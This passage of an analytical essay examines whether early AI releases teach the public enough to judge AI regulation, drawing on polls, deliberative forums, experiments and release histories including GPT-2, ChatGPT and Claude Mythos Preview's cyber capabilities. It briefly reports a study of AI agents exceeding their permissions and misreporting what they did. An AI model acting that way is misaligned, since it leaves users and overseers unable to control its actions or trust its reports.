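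In February, Pew had offered "not sure" as an option, and 16 percent chose it (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). Still, 63 percent said "too quickly," while 19 percent thought the pace about right and 2 percent thought it too slow. The two polls were seven months apart, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people without a firm view tend to choose "about right" or "too slow" when they can't answer "not sure," and that the majority for "too fast" does not depend on them. YouGov (2026) got a somewhat higher figure, 71 percent, from a similar question in May.

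Opinion has therefore changed more in strength than in direction. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, about twice as many Americans were mainly concerned about AI as were mainly excited, and now nearly six times as many are. Jones's respondents still support AI development on average, as Americans did in 2018, but less strongly. The two findings are compatible, since people can want AI development to continue and still think it is going too fast.

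### Agreement on aims, less on rules

A general leaning toward caution doesn't show what kind of regulation people prefer. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) tested this with a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between pairs of invented proposals whose features vary at random. If a feature makes people choose a proposal more often, they prefer that feature on average. In December 2025, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States compared proposals that aimed at either innovation or safety, put either governments or technology firms in charge, and worked at either the national or the international level.

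People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. The preference for safety held for proposals about AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. It also held in every country studied, although in China the difference was not statistically significant.

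Random answers would not produce such a consistent result. But a gap of 12 points could come from a mild preference that most people share, or from a strong preference among a minority while everyone else chooses almost at random. People in different countries also agreed less about who should make the rules. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference between firms and governments.

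American polls find much the same. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC survey said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Fox News found that eight in ten voters wanted careful development rather than a race with countries like China, but they split almost evenly over whether the industry (28 percent), state governments (26 percent) or Congress (24 percent) should oversee it. This might mean that people have no considered view on who should regulate AI, or that they have thought about it and disagree, and a poll can't show which.

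One poll gives some reason not to treat how often people use AI as a measure of how much they know about it. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports Bryson Gillette's poll of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Respondents took a 16-question test on what AI can already do. High scorers were more likely than low scorers to want strong regulation, yet they used AI about as much as other adults. Daily users also supported regulation, but 39 percent of them were willing to support unrestricted development, the same share as among the lowest scorers. The poll shows only correlations, and its sponsor takes a side in the debate.

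### What changes when people deliberate

Deliberative polling, developed in the 1980s by the American political scientist James Fishkin, tries to measure what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly. Researchers have since run more than 150 such polls in 50 countries, according to the Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*.

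One of the largest on AI took place in October 2023, when Meta, the owner of Facebook, and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab asked people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how chatbots should behave. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. It went through five steps:

1. The polling firm YouGov carried out a baseline survey of about 16,000 people. A third of them were interested in taking part, and the organizers invited most of these and kept the rest as a control group.
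2. Participants received a briefing with arguments for and against 38 proposals. An advisory committee had checked it.
3. Over a weekend, they discussed the proposals in small groups by video. Software managed the queue of speakers, encouraged quiet members to talk and stepped in if someone was uncivil.
4. Each group agreed on questions and put them to panels of experts with competing views.
5. Participants answered the survey again, and so did the control group, which had received no briefing and joined no discussion.

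In all, 1,545 people took part and 1,108 served as controls. The control group matters because opinions can change over a few weeks for unrelated reasons, such as a news story. The figures below are changes among participants and are not adjusted for changes in the control group.

On some rules, opinion reversed. Before the weekend, 44 percent of the American participants thought chatbots should use a person's past conversations to improve the service even without informing them, and 36 percent were opposed. Afterward, 34 percent were in favor and 52 percent opposed. Spanish opinion also reversed. For a version that required companies to inform users and let them see and delete their history, American support rose from 67 to 78 percent, and the share who didn't know fell from 11 to 3 percent. Deliberation sometimes reduced support for protections. The share of Americans who wanted a chatbot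 to disclose in every reply that it was a bot fell from 34 to 19 percent, and in all four countries more people came to see AI's impact as positive.

Participants also learned some facts, though fewer than the term "considered judgement" might imply. In the United States, the share who could say what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", or state something false as if it were true, rose from 34 to only 50 percent after a weekend on the subject.

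Premise 1 is about people who haven't used AI, but about 60 percent of participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot before the event. That is probably more than in the general population, since half of Americans told NORC a year and a half later that they never used AI in everyday life. By the second survey the figure had risen to about 70 percent, so some participants evidently tried a chatbot in the meantime, which may explain part of the change in opinion.

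Chang and colleagues found that users and non-users generally held similar views and changed them in the same direction. Non-users tended to be more cautious. The widest gaps were in the United States, where users were 20 to 30 points more likely to say that people should be free to use chatbots however they like, including for romantic relationships. Most gaps narrowed after deliberation, but in Brazil and Spain users and non-users moved further apart on whether chatbots should be allowed to be offensive.

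This is the most useful evidence on premise 1, and it is mixed. A weekend of information and argument changed many answers, so many people must have lacked considered judgements about detailed rules beforehand. But people who had used chatbots changed their minds too, so experience with chatbots had not given them those judgements. Non-users could take part in the same discussions and reach much the same conclusions. Both groups had lacked information and an occasion to think about the question. However, the proposals concerned how a chatbot should treat its users, and people might find it harder to judge rules for a model that can break into computer systems or do a scientist's job.

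In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India deliberated on AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Six companies that build or use AI, including Meta and Microsoft, took part in the project. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but were open to those uses with safeguards, such as requiring an agent to ask for approval before it completes an action. These views are much more specific than a wish for caution, and participants reached them while agents were still new.

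In another controlled experiment, by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues, participants became more supportive of using AI in decision-making after learning about concrete cases, according to a summary in Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. Learning about AI can therefore make people either more or less willing to restrict it, depending on the question.

Some AI systems affect people who don't use them. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado deliberated in October 2025 on Colorado's AI law, which covers algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical care. An employer or landlord uses such a system, and applicants are subject to its decisions, perhaps without knowing that the system exists. Releasing a chatbot to the public gives applicants no experience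 of this kind of AI.

### Deliberating with a chatbot

A chatbot can also explain a policy and argue about it, so people might reach considered judgements by discussing the rules with one. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tested something close to this in *DeliberationBench*, using 65 proposals from four earlier American deliberative polls. About half the proposals came from the Meta forum, and the others were on taxes, benefits, climate and elections. The study had 4,088 Americans rate a set of these proposals, talk to one of six leading chatbots and rate the proposals again. Three quarters discussed the proposals with the chatbot, and the rest, the control group, talked to it about travel.

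Average opinion on both the AI proposals and the other political proposals tended to move in the same direction as in the original deliberative poll. After conversations averaging about ten minutes, 44 percent of participants said their views had changed. On a scale from 0 to 10, individual answers moved by an average of 1.30 points on the AI proposals and 0.94 on the others. Weaker initial opinions about AI would explain the larger change on the AI proposals, although the chatbots might also have been more persuasive about AI.

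The chatbot conversations only partly reproduced the effects of deliberation. In the original polls, participants' views moved closer together and the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed. After the chatbot conversations, views were slightly more spread out than before, though not significantly more than in the control group, and the gap between the parties did not shrink. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear, which people with opposing politics are less likely to do, but they did not test this explanation. They also point out that a deliberative poll is not a perfect standard, because someone has to choose what goes into the briefing.

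The control group bears most directly on the experience argument. Its members also used a chatbot, to talk about travel for a few minutes. Their opinions on AI rules did not detectably shift in the same direction as those of participants who discussed the rules. Months of regular use might teach people more than such a brief conversation.

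## What using AI teaches people about governing it

Premise 2 of the experience argument is that using AI gives people what they were missing to make a considered judgement about its rules. Users tend to hold different views from non-users. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), members of the public who used generative AI more were more opposed to banning AI systems that have experiences of their own, and less likely to think such systems would be dangerous. *LLMs for health* (2026) found that people who had used chatbots expected more benefit from asking them about health than people who had only heard of them. The risks people saw depended on factors such as education and politics rather than on chatbot use, with better educated and more left-wing respondents seeing more.

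These correlations may have little to do with learning, because people who already like AI are more likely to try it. In spring 2022, before ChatGPT existed, researchers in Denmark asked a panel of adults whether the benefits of AI in healthcare outweighed the risks. Among those who later tried ChatGPT, 62 percent had said yes, compared with 35 percent of those who never tried it. To find out what people learn from using AI, researchers have to decide at random who uses it, or at least follow the same people from before they start.

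### Three work tasks with ChatGPT

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, ran an experiment of this kind in July 2023. The polling firm YouGov recruited 1,041 British adults of working age who had ChatGPT accounts. Most had little practice with it. Only 30 percent used it at least once a week, and 23 percent said they never did.

The researchers randomly assigned 504 people to do three short tasks with ChatGPT and 537 to do them without it. Participants improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answered questions about a complicated passage. The top 10% of each group earned a bonus. Both groups then answered the same questions about AI, their jobs and social policy. The whole survey took about 28 minutes.

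Haslberger and colleagues found that using ChatGPT made people more positive about AI and no more worried about losing their own jobs, either to a machine or to someone better with technology. Before collecting any data, they had predicted that it would make people more negative about AI and more afraid for their jobs. Users were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely than the control group to say that AI would benefit people like them and that AI products did more good than harm. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to agree that AI "poses a serious threat to humanity" or that the government should limit some forms of it.

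Users did become clearly more supportive of state-funded retraining, and there was weaker evidence that their support for unemployment benefits and guaranteed jobs also rose. Haslberger and colleagues call this response "sociotropic", meaning that it reflects concern for society rather than for oneself. On their account, users expected to gain from AI but thought that others might lose through no fault of their own. The experiment didn't test that explanation directly, and the rise in support for retraining came entirely from men. The abstract of the journal version, *Rage against the machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2025), reports only the findings on job fears and on policies that help people adapt, and leaves out the shift in attitudes to AI.

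Participants also wrote a few sentences about what mattered most in dealing with AI's effects on work. Users wrote slightly more about the limits of AI and slightly less about lost jobs, but the tone of their answers was no more positive. (The researchers had to discard 37 answers from the ChatGPT group because ChatGPT had probably written them.)

This is good evidence that half an hour with a chatbot can change what people say about regulation, but much weaker evidence that it improves their judgement. Improving an email with ChatGPT shows someone that it is useful for emails, but tells them almost nothing about whether AI threatens humanity. Yet opinions on that question changed about as much as opinions on whether AI is useful. A defender of early release could reply that alarming headlines had made people too fearful and that using ChatGPT corrected this. The experiment can't settle the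 matter because it measured how opinions changed, not whether they became more accurate.

Participants also answered within minutes of finishing the tasks, so nobody knows whether the change lasted a week. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) describes its findings as specific to mid-2023, when few workplaces had adopted ChatGPT, and notes that people may feel more at risk as companies use AI more widely.

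### Working for an algorithm

People also encounter AI when someone else uses it to make decisions about them. In February 2023 researchers studied this kind of contact on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where employers pay people to do small tasks. They invited 2,375 American workers to take part, of whom 1,502 completed the last of three stages:

1. Workers said whether they supported using a predictive algorithm instead of a human to make various public decisions, such as where to send police patrols, whom to release on parole and who should get food stamps.
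2. Three days later they learned whether they had got a task that paid $3, which most wanted, or one that paid $1. Some read that an algorithm had made this choice, others that a member of staff had. In reality it was random, and the work was the same: rating the tone of eight short comments. Some workers rated experts' predictions about AI, mostly positive or mostly negative. The rest rated predictions about fashion.
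3. Four to seven days after the task, what looked like a different employer asked them about the public decisions again.

Being assigned work by an algorithm made people less satisfied with the assignment and led them to put less effort into the task. But their views on public policy did not detectably change, whether the algorithm had given them the better-paid task or the worse one. Of these people, 73 percent correctly recalled that an algorithm had made the decision.

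The comments changed people's views, and the effect was still there days later. Compared with workers who had read about fashion, those who had read mostly positive comments about AI were 12 points more likely to support using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and those who had read mostly negative comments were 8 points less likely. Skeptics became more favorable after reading about AI's advantages, so people were not just picking out the comments they already agreed with. But most of the changes were small, and opinion on parole hardly moved.

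Eight short comments therefore changed people's policy views more than having an algorithm decide their pay did. This counts against the experience argument, but the experience was only a single decision with $2 at stake. A person who loses a job or a welfare payment to an algorithm might draw stronger conclusions.

### Why contact mattered in one experiment and not the other

The British participants used AI as a tool, whereas the American workers were subject to its decisions. Someone who works with a chatbot sees what it can do, which was new and impressive to many people in the summer of 2023. The American workers had less to learn from, because a worker who gets a task from an algorithm sees only the outcome, not how good the algorithm is.

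The questions also differed. Haslberger and colleagues asked whether people agreed with broad statements about AI, which people can answer based on how they feel about AI at that moment. The Mechanical Turk questions were about particular decisions by public officials. To draw on their own experience, workers would have had to reason from a website's hiring algorithm to a parole board. They may have seen no connection between the two, or seen one and rejected it as a poor guide.

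The delay before the final survey is a less likely explanation. The British participants answered immediately and the Americans answered days later, but the American researchers also asked some questions right after the task, and the algorithm made no difference then either.

Another early experiment supports the idea that people learn mainly about the system they use. *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) describes an April 2023 experiment with 220 participants. It compared people who did and did not have a short conversation with a chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Those who talked to the chatbot feared it less, enjoyed it more and became more realistic and critical about its abilities. They also became less afraid of AI in medicine, but not of its more abstract or speculative uses, and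 their hopes for what AI could do for society did not change.

This experiment was too small to contradict the British one. If the two groups were about equal in size, it could reliably detect only differences of around 0.4 standard deviations, and a shift of 7 to 10 points on a yes-or-no question is around half that size. In both experiments, though, people who had just used a chatbot became more aware of its limits, so they learned about the product rather than the rules for it.

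### Following people for longer

The Danish researchers went back to their panel in 2024, by which time a fifth of the 5,899 participants had tried ChatGPT. In 2022, 37 percent of the panel had been unsure about AI in healthcare. Among these people, 29 percent of those who later tried ChatGPT now thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 14 percent of those who did not try it. A large difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and diabetes, which about half the panel had. Among people who already had an opinion in 2022, those who tried ChatGPT did not become clearly more positive or negative, but they were less likely than the others to become unsure.

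ChatGPT seems to have helped undecided people make up their minds, mostly in favor of AI. But people chose for themselves whether to use it, so the undecided people who tried it may already have been leaning that way. It is also an odd basis for such an opinion, because a general chatbot reveals little about whether a hospital's software reads scans correctly. Across the whole panel, however, the share who thought the risks outweighed the benefits rose from 3.3 to 6.7 percent, so something other than personal use, perhaps the news, must also have affected opinion.

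All four studies date from 2022 to 2024 and concern models much weaker than today's. GPT-3.5 could answer questions, but it could not work on a task for hours or act on other computers. Newer studies cover longer contact, but most measure people's opinions of the chatbot rather than their views on how governments should regulate it. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes*, 52 people chatted with an AI as they would with a friend for five days. They came to see it as more empathetic, but their general attitudes toward AI stayed the same. *Attitudes towards AI counseling* also found no significant change in general attitudes after a counseling chat, whether participants believed they were talking to a machine or a person. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people found a chatbot more competent and useful from one session to the next, and felt closer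 to it. These results fit the pattern that Schmidt and colleagues found, although the smallest study could easily have missed a modest change in general attitudes.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. Their average score for positive attitudes to AI fell from 3.84 to 3.65 and their score for negative attitudes fell from 3.45 to 3.17, while they reported growing more dependent on it. The study had no comparison group of non-users, so these changes could reflect a wider change in mood. Still, they are not what one would expect from premise 2, since people who were steadily learning about AI would presumably form firmer views of it, not weaker ones. The scores don't show whether people were learning something or just getting used to AI.

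Hearing arguments about AI can change people's views much more than these conversations did. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a public event at Harvard with a talk and a two-sided discussion. The audience's median estimate of the chance that advanced AI, developed unimpeded, poses an existential risk rose from 50 to 70 percent, and the people least familiar with the subject changed their estimates most. The audience had chosen to attend and was hardly typical, but its response still contrasts sharply with the British experiment, in which using ChatGPT made people less worried about AI's threat to humanity. Neither result shows which group was closer to the truth.

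A better test of premise 2 would give one random group a current AI agent for several months and another the same number of hours of briefings and debate, then ask both about specific rules and check how much they knew. A registered trial, *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, does part of this. It compares practical instruction in using AI with information about risks such as job losses and bias, and measures both policy preferences and willingness to use AI.

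### Why users rarely see rare failures

Even after long use of a current model, people would be badly placed to judge the risk of rare events. Psychologists call a choice a "decision from description" when the person is told the odds, and a "decision from experience" when the person has to learn them by trying. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared the two with 100 students in Haifa, who chose between gambles for small sums of money. Half the students read the probabilities. The others could click on two buttons as often as they liked, with each click showing one possible outcome, before making a choice that counted.

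In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. It attracted 36 percent of the students who had read the odds and 72 percent of those who had learned by clicking.

The students clicked too few times to judge the odds accurately. They typically made about 15 clicks per problem, or around seven per button, and a person who tries a 10 percent risk seven times has a 48 percent chance of never seeing it happen. Across all six problems, 78 percent of students saw the rare event less often than its true probability implied. When an event is rare and each person's sample is small, most people see it too rarely and a few see it too often, even though the average across everyone is right.

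The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose that a model fails seriously once in every 10,000 uses and that each use carries the same risk. The probability that someone gets through 500 uses without a failure is

(1 − 1/10,000)^500 ≈ 0.951.

So about 95 percent of people who have used the model 500 times have never seen it fail this way. At ten uses a day, they would reach 500 uses in 50 days and would probably feel they knew the product well. It would take about 6,900 uses, or almost two years at that pace, before half of them had seen a failure. After 500 uses without a failure, a careful user could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 170, which is still 60 times the true rate.

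If a million people each use the model 500 times, however, there will be about 50,000 failures. The great majority of users will see none, and most of the rest will see only one, so someone has to collect the cases and count them. The company that hosts the model is usually best placed to do this because it can keep the logs. Early release can therefore produce knowledge about rare failures that users don't have, but the public gets it only if the company looks for the failures and publishes what it finds.

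The calculation also assumes that people notice a failure when it happens. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about ways AI agents go wrong, such as exceeding their permissions or misreporting what they have done. The failures participants rated most severe were also those they considered hardest to notice. If users noticed only a quarter of the failures in the example above, almost 99 percent of users would be unaware of any after 500 uses.

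People who learn odds from experience tend to give rare events less weight than people who are told the odds, and researchers disagree about how much of this gap comes from small samples. Some have argued that sampling error explains it, but Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people who learn from experience also underweight rare events for other reasons. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) describes this underweighting as one of the most robust findings about decisions from experience. Publishing a model's failure rate would correct for small samples, but it might not correct for the other causes. In later experiments, people who knew the odds chose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. They preferred the certain loss at first, but came to prefer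 the gamble after seeing the results of fewer than five rounds. A published warning about AI may similarly lose its effect after a few weeks without a failure.

Descriptions can mislead people too, because those who only read about a rare event tend to give it too much weight. In another of the Haifa problems, students chose between a certain 3 points and an 80 percent chance of 4. The gamble is better on average, and 88 percent of the students who had learned by clicking chose it, compared with 36 percent of those who had read the odds. So people who know AI only from alarming news stories may overestimate some dangers, and using it could make their views more accurate. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. Parents read that number, while doctors know it but have also seen many vaccinated children who were fine. A sensible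 judgement about the vaccine requires both the number and some sense of how rarely the harm occurs.

### What users can find out for themselves

People who use a model can judge well whether it is useful to them, and the British participants who used ChatGPT overwhelmingly rated it as useful. Lawmakers need this kind of information because non-users may underestimate what people lose when a rule restricts a product. But a product can be useful to its users and still be bad for society. Half of American adults use chatbots, yet 40 percent expect AI to make society worse, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026).

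Users also discover everyday errors, including some that developers miss. Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 4,367 that described an agent going wrong, which they sorted into 23 types of failure. Among the most common was an agent that kept running without making progress, using up the customer's time and computing budget, a problem researchers had hardly studied. But users' memories did not reliably show how often things went wrong, because participants forgot many failures until the researchers described specific examples. People also have trouble spotting errors on subjects they don't know. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports that 63 to 70 percent of people in Britain at least somewhat trust what chatbots tell them about subjects such as health, law and elections.

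Dependence is the best example in support of premise 2. Someone can read that people come to rely on AI, but they may not appreciate how hard it is to stop until they try. This knowledge is directly relevant to rules for AI companions, or to how easily customers should be able to switch providers. Even so, users can report that they rely on AI more than they used to, as the participants in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* did, but they can't easily tell whether their writing or reasoning has become slightly worse.

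Personal use of AI is a poor guide to the risk of rare catastrophes. If a catastrophe has never happened, even the combined records of a billion users contain no example of it. People have to judge the risk from tests, smaller incidents and arguments about how the harm would happen.

Using AI also teaches people little about its effects on others. Someone who translates a letter with a chatbot doesn't see the translator who lost the work, and someone who uses a voice-cloning tool may never meet a person whom a criminal deceives with it. The British participants did want more help for workers who might lose out, which suggests that using AI can prompt people to think about others. But they were only imagining those effects, and people need employment figures and crime reports to know how large the effects are.

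The public can judge unreleased models from experience only by extrapolating from weaker ones. This can lead people to underestimate the newer models, because using a model also teaches them what it can't do. In July 2023, the participants who had just used ChatGPT wrote slightly more about AI's limits than the control group did. They were right about the model they had used. But by 2026 AI agents could work on a task for hours and act on other computers, so any opinion about regulation based on the 2023 model's limits was out of date.

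## Information hazards of an early release

Premise 4 of the experience argument is that the value of the public's learning outweighs the harm from early release. Some of that harm comes from information. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. False information falls outside the definition, so a chatbot's invented medical advice isn't an information hazard, even if it harms someone.

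Bostrom classified these hazards partly by the kind of information that spreads. A data hazard comes from detailed information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a well-prepared person can work out, sometimes knowing only that the thing is possible. An attention hazard can arise even when everything is already public, because pointing to one dangerous possibility saves an adversary from searching through many. Secrecy can also attract attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British prime minister Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

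He cataloged these harms but did not estimate how common or serious they are, or weigh them against the benefits of information, and premise 4 requires both.

### What a release reveals and what it hands over

Releasing a model creates two hazards that are easy to confuse. The first is that others learn that a certain ability is possible, roughly how the developer achieved it, and that customers want it. This information matters most to rival companies and governments, which can build their own models. The second is that people can use the ability itself. Someone who could neither build a model nor find a flaw in a bank's software unaided may be able to find such a flaw with the released model.

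A company that announces a model but keeps it private creates the first hazard without the second, because rivals learn what is possible but criminals get nothing to use. Offering a hosted model with filters gives criminals some of the model's abilities, and publishing the weights gives them all of those abilities. A company that neither releases nor announces a model avoids both hazards as long as the model stays secret, but then the public learns nothing.

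An announcement is enough to tell people that a danger exists, but a developer can't give them firsthand experience of it without handing over at least some of the dangerous ability. For a dangerous model, premise 4 depends on whether that experience is worth the additional risk.

### When disclosure helps defenders

Information about a weakness can help both the people who want to fix it and those who want to exploit it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out the conditions under which publishing research reduces its misuse. Publication helps attackers less if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway or cannot apply it. It helps them most when they are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it. The benefit to defenders depends on whether they already know about the problem, whether a fix exists,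 and how hard it is to get the fix to everyone who needs it.

Software flaws often meet the conditions for disclosure. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. Some viruses are much harder to defend against. Scientists have found no vaccine for HIV despite decades of work, so publishing how to make such a virus would help attackers far more than defenders.

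Whether it is safer to publish a software flaw or keep it secret depends heavily on how quickly defenders can fix it. As a rough example, suppose attackers need two weeks to exploit a published flaw and defenders need four weeks to fix it. Publication then leaves people exposed for two weeks. If the researcher who found the flaw keeps quiet, attackers might still find it themselves, with probability *p*. Defenders might then take eight weeks to notice the attacks and four more to fix the flaw, so the expected exposure is 12*p* weeks. Publication is safer if *p* is above 2/12, or about 17 percent.

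If the defense instead takes ten years, or 520 weeks, as a vaccine might, publication exposes people for 518 weeks and silence exposes them for an expected 528*p* weeks, so publication is safer only if *p* is above 98 percent. With the software flaw, a researcher can do better than either publication or silence by telling the software's maker a few weeks before everyone else, but that much warning would make almost no difference with the virus.

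The contrast between software and biology has exceptions. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that publishing biological research could be worthwhile if scientists can develop a treatment reasonably quickly. Some security flaws, meanwhile, are hard to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many offices and hotels use, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to replace the system in each building.

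People who misuse AI often exploit habits rather than code. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. People have good reasons to rely on familiar voices, and no software update can change that habit. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases. They did not count benefits unrelated to security, such as public understanding, so a release that increases misuse could still satisfy premise 4 if people learn enough from it.

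### GPT-2 and the first staged release

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it called its release plan an experiment in "responsible disclosure", an idea from computer security. It published the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but withheld the larger versions and the training data. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the release, the company feared that people would use the larger models to generate fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

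*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says OpenAI hoped to use the delay to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI published the larger models partly because it had found "minimal evidence of misuse". That finding is limited because the full model was not yet available and OpenAI could see little of what people did with the smaller ones on their own computers. Propagandists may also have found GPT-2 too clumsy to be worth using.

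The announcement itself created a hazard by drawing attention to the withheld model. That August, two master's students at Brown University published their own version of GPT-2 to show that anyone determined could build one, which made holding back the weights futile. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticized OpenAI's delay, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released a similar model, he acknowledged the dangers but argued that they were a reason for openness, because researchers needed the tools to guard against misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe objected that this reasoning came from computer security, where defenders can usually patch the flaws that researchers expose. Readers who learn that any article might be fake have no comparable fix, and they may start to distrust true articles as well.

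OpenAI later came to see its caution over GPT-2 as misplaced. The model was probably less dangerous than the company had feared, but the company knew this only in hindsight, and the delay did the public little harm because few people could have run GPT-2 anyway. The harmless release of a weak model is also poor evidence that stronger ones are safe to release.

### ChatGPT as a signal to rivals

ChatGPT taught specialists little about how to build a chatbot. OpenAI had already published the main training method, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns from the ratings, and it kept ChatGPT's weights private. Google had announced a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but had not opened it to general use. Rivals learned from ChatGPT that a very large number of people wanted such a product. If faster AI development counts as a harm, this was mostly what Bostrom calls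 an attention hazard.

The timing of rivals' announcements suggests that they were reacting to ChatGPT. In December 2022 The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". On February 6, 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Google announced a chatbot named Bard. Microsoft presented its own chatbot the next day, and the Chinese company Baidu followed in March. At first ChatGPT sped up these companies' product launches more than their research, though the investment that followed paid for research too.

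Anthropic had tried to avoid setting off such a reaction. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, explained that the company wanted to be careful about demonstrating advanced capabilities, even when it didn't publish how they worked. Anthropic released Claude that month, after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Holding Claude back delayed the race by about eight months at most, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

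This supports the reply that some other release would have started the race anyway. At least two other companies had capable chatbots ready, and either might have launched one within a year or two. But not every release would have started the race. Character.AI had opened a chatbot to the public that September, and in mid-November Meta put a model for scientific writing online, then withdrew it three days later after criticism. Neither caused a reaction close to the one ChatGPT did. If the race was inevitable, OpenAI is responsible only for starting it sooner, but that could still mean many months sooner.

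Shevlane and Dafoe reject the general form of this reply. Any developer can argue that a rival will soon publish the same thing, and if every developer reasons this way, nobody holds back. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. In 2022, however, no one could hold the whole field to such a decision, so a company that waited had no assurance that others would wait too.

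ChatGPT's launch also exposes a problem with the weak version of the experience argument, that releasing AI makes people pay attention to it. Those people include investors and rival companies. A launch big enough to get the attention of voters and legislators will probably get competitors' attention too, and competitors can usually act sooner than a legislature.

### Claude Mythos Preview and a head start for defenders

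Anthropic had much stronger evidence that Claude Mythos Preview was dangerous than OpenAI had for GPT-2. By the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Anthropic gave selected organizations restricted access through Project Glasswing so they could fix their software first. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this "differential access". It resembles warning a software maker about a flaw before publishing it, except that Anthropic was sharing a tool for finding flaws.

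Outsiders could not easily check how dangerous Claude Mythos Preview was. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the AI critic Gary Marcus quotes a skeptic who suspected it was "overhyped" and complained that people couldn't evaluate it for themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, was able to test it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was more capable than earlier ones and significantly better at simulated attacks that required many steps.

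Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence, treating finding a flaw and exploiting one as separate skills. To measure exploitation, it combined the results of about fifteen tests into an index. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months) and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

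The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Serious flaws recorded for 21 organizations were 142 percent above their 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use, and organizations that search harder will find more flaws with any good model. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer of curl saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. The startup AISLE also claimed that some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, which would mean attackers already had part of this ability.

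Epoch AI's estimate suggests that other developers, had they kept to the trend, would have matched Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting flaws around November 2026, so restricting the model could have gained roughly seven months. About two months into that period, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model and were meant to give the public most of Fable 5's benefits without its most dangerous skills. Three days after the release, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw the model for almost three weeks.

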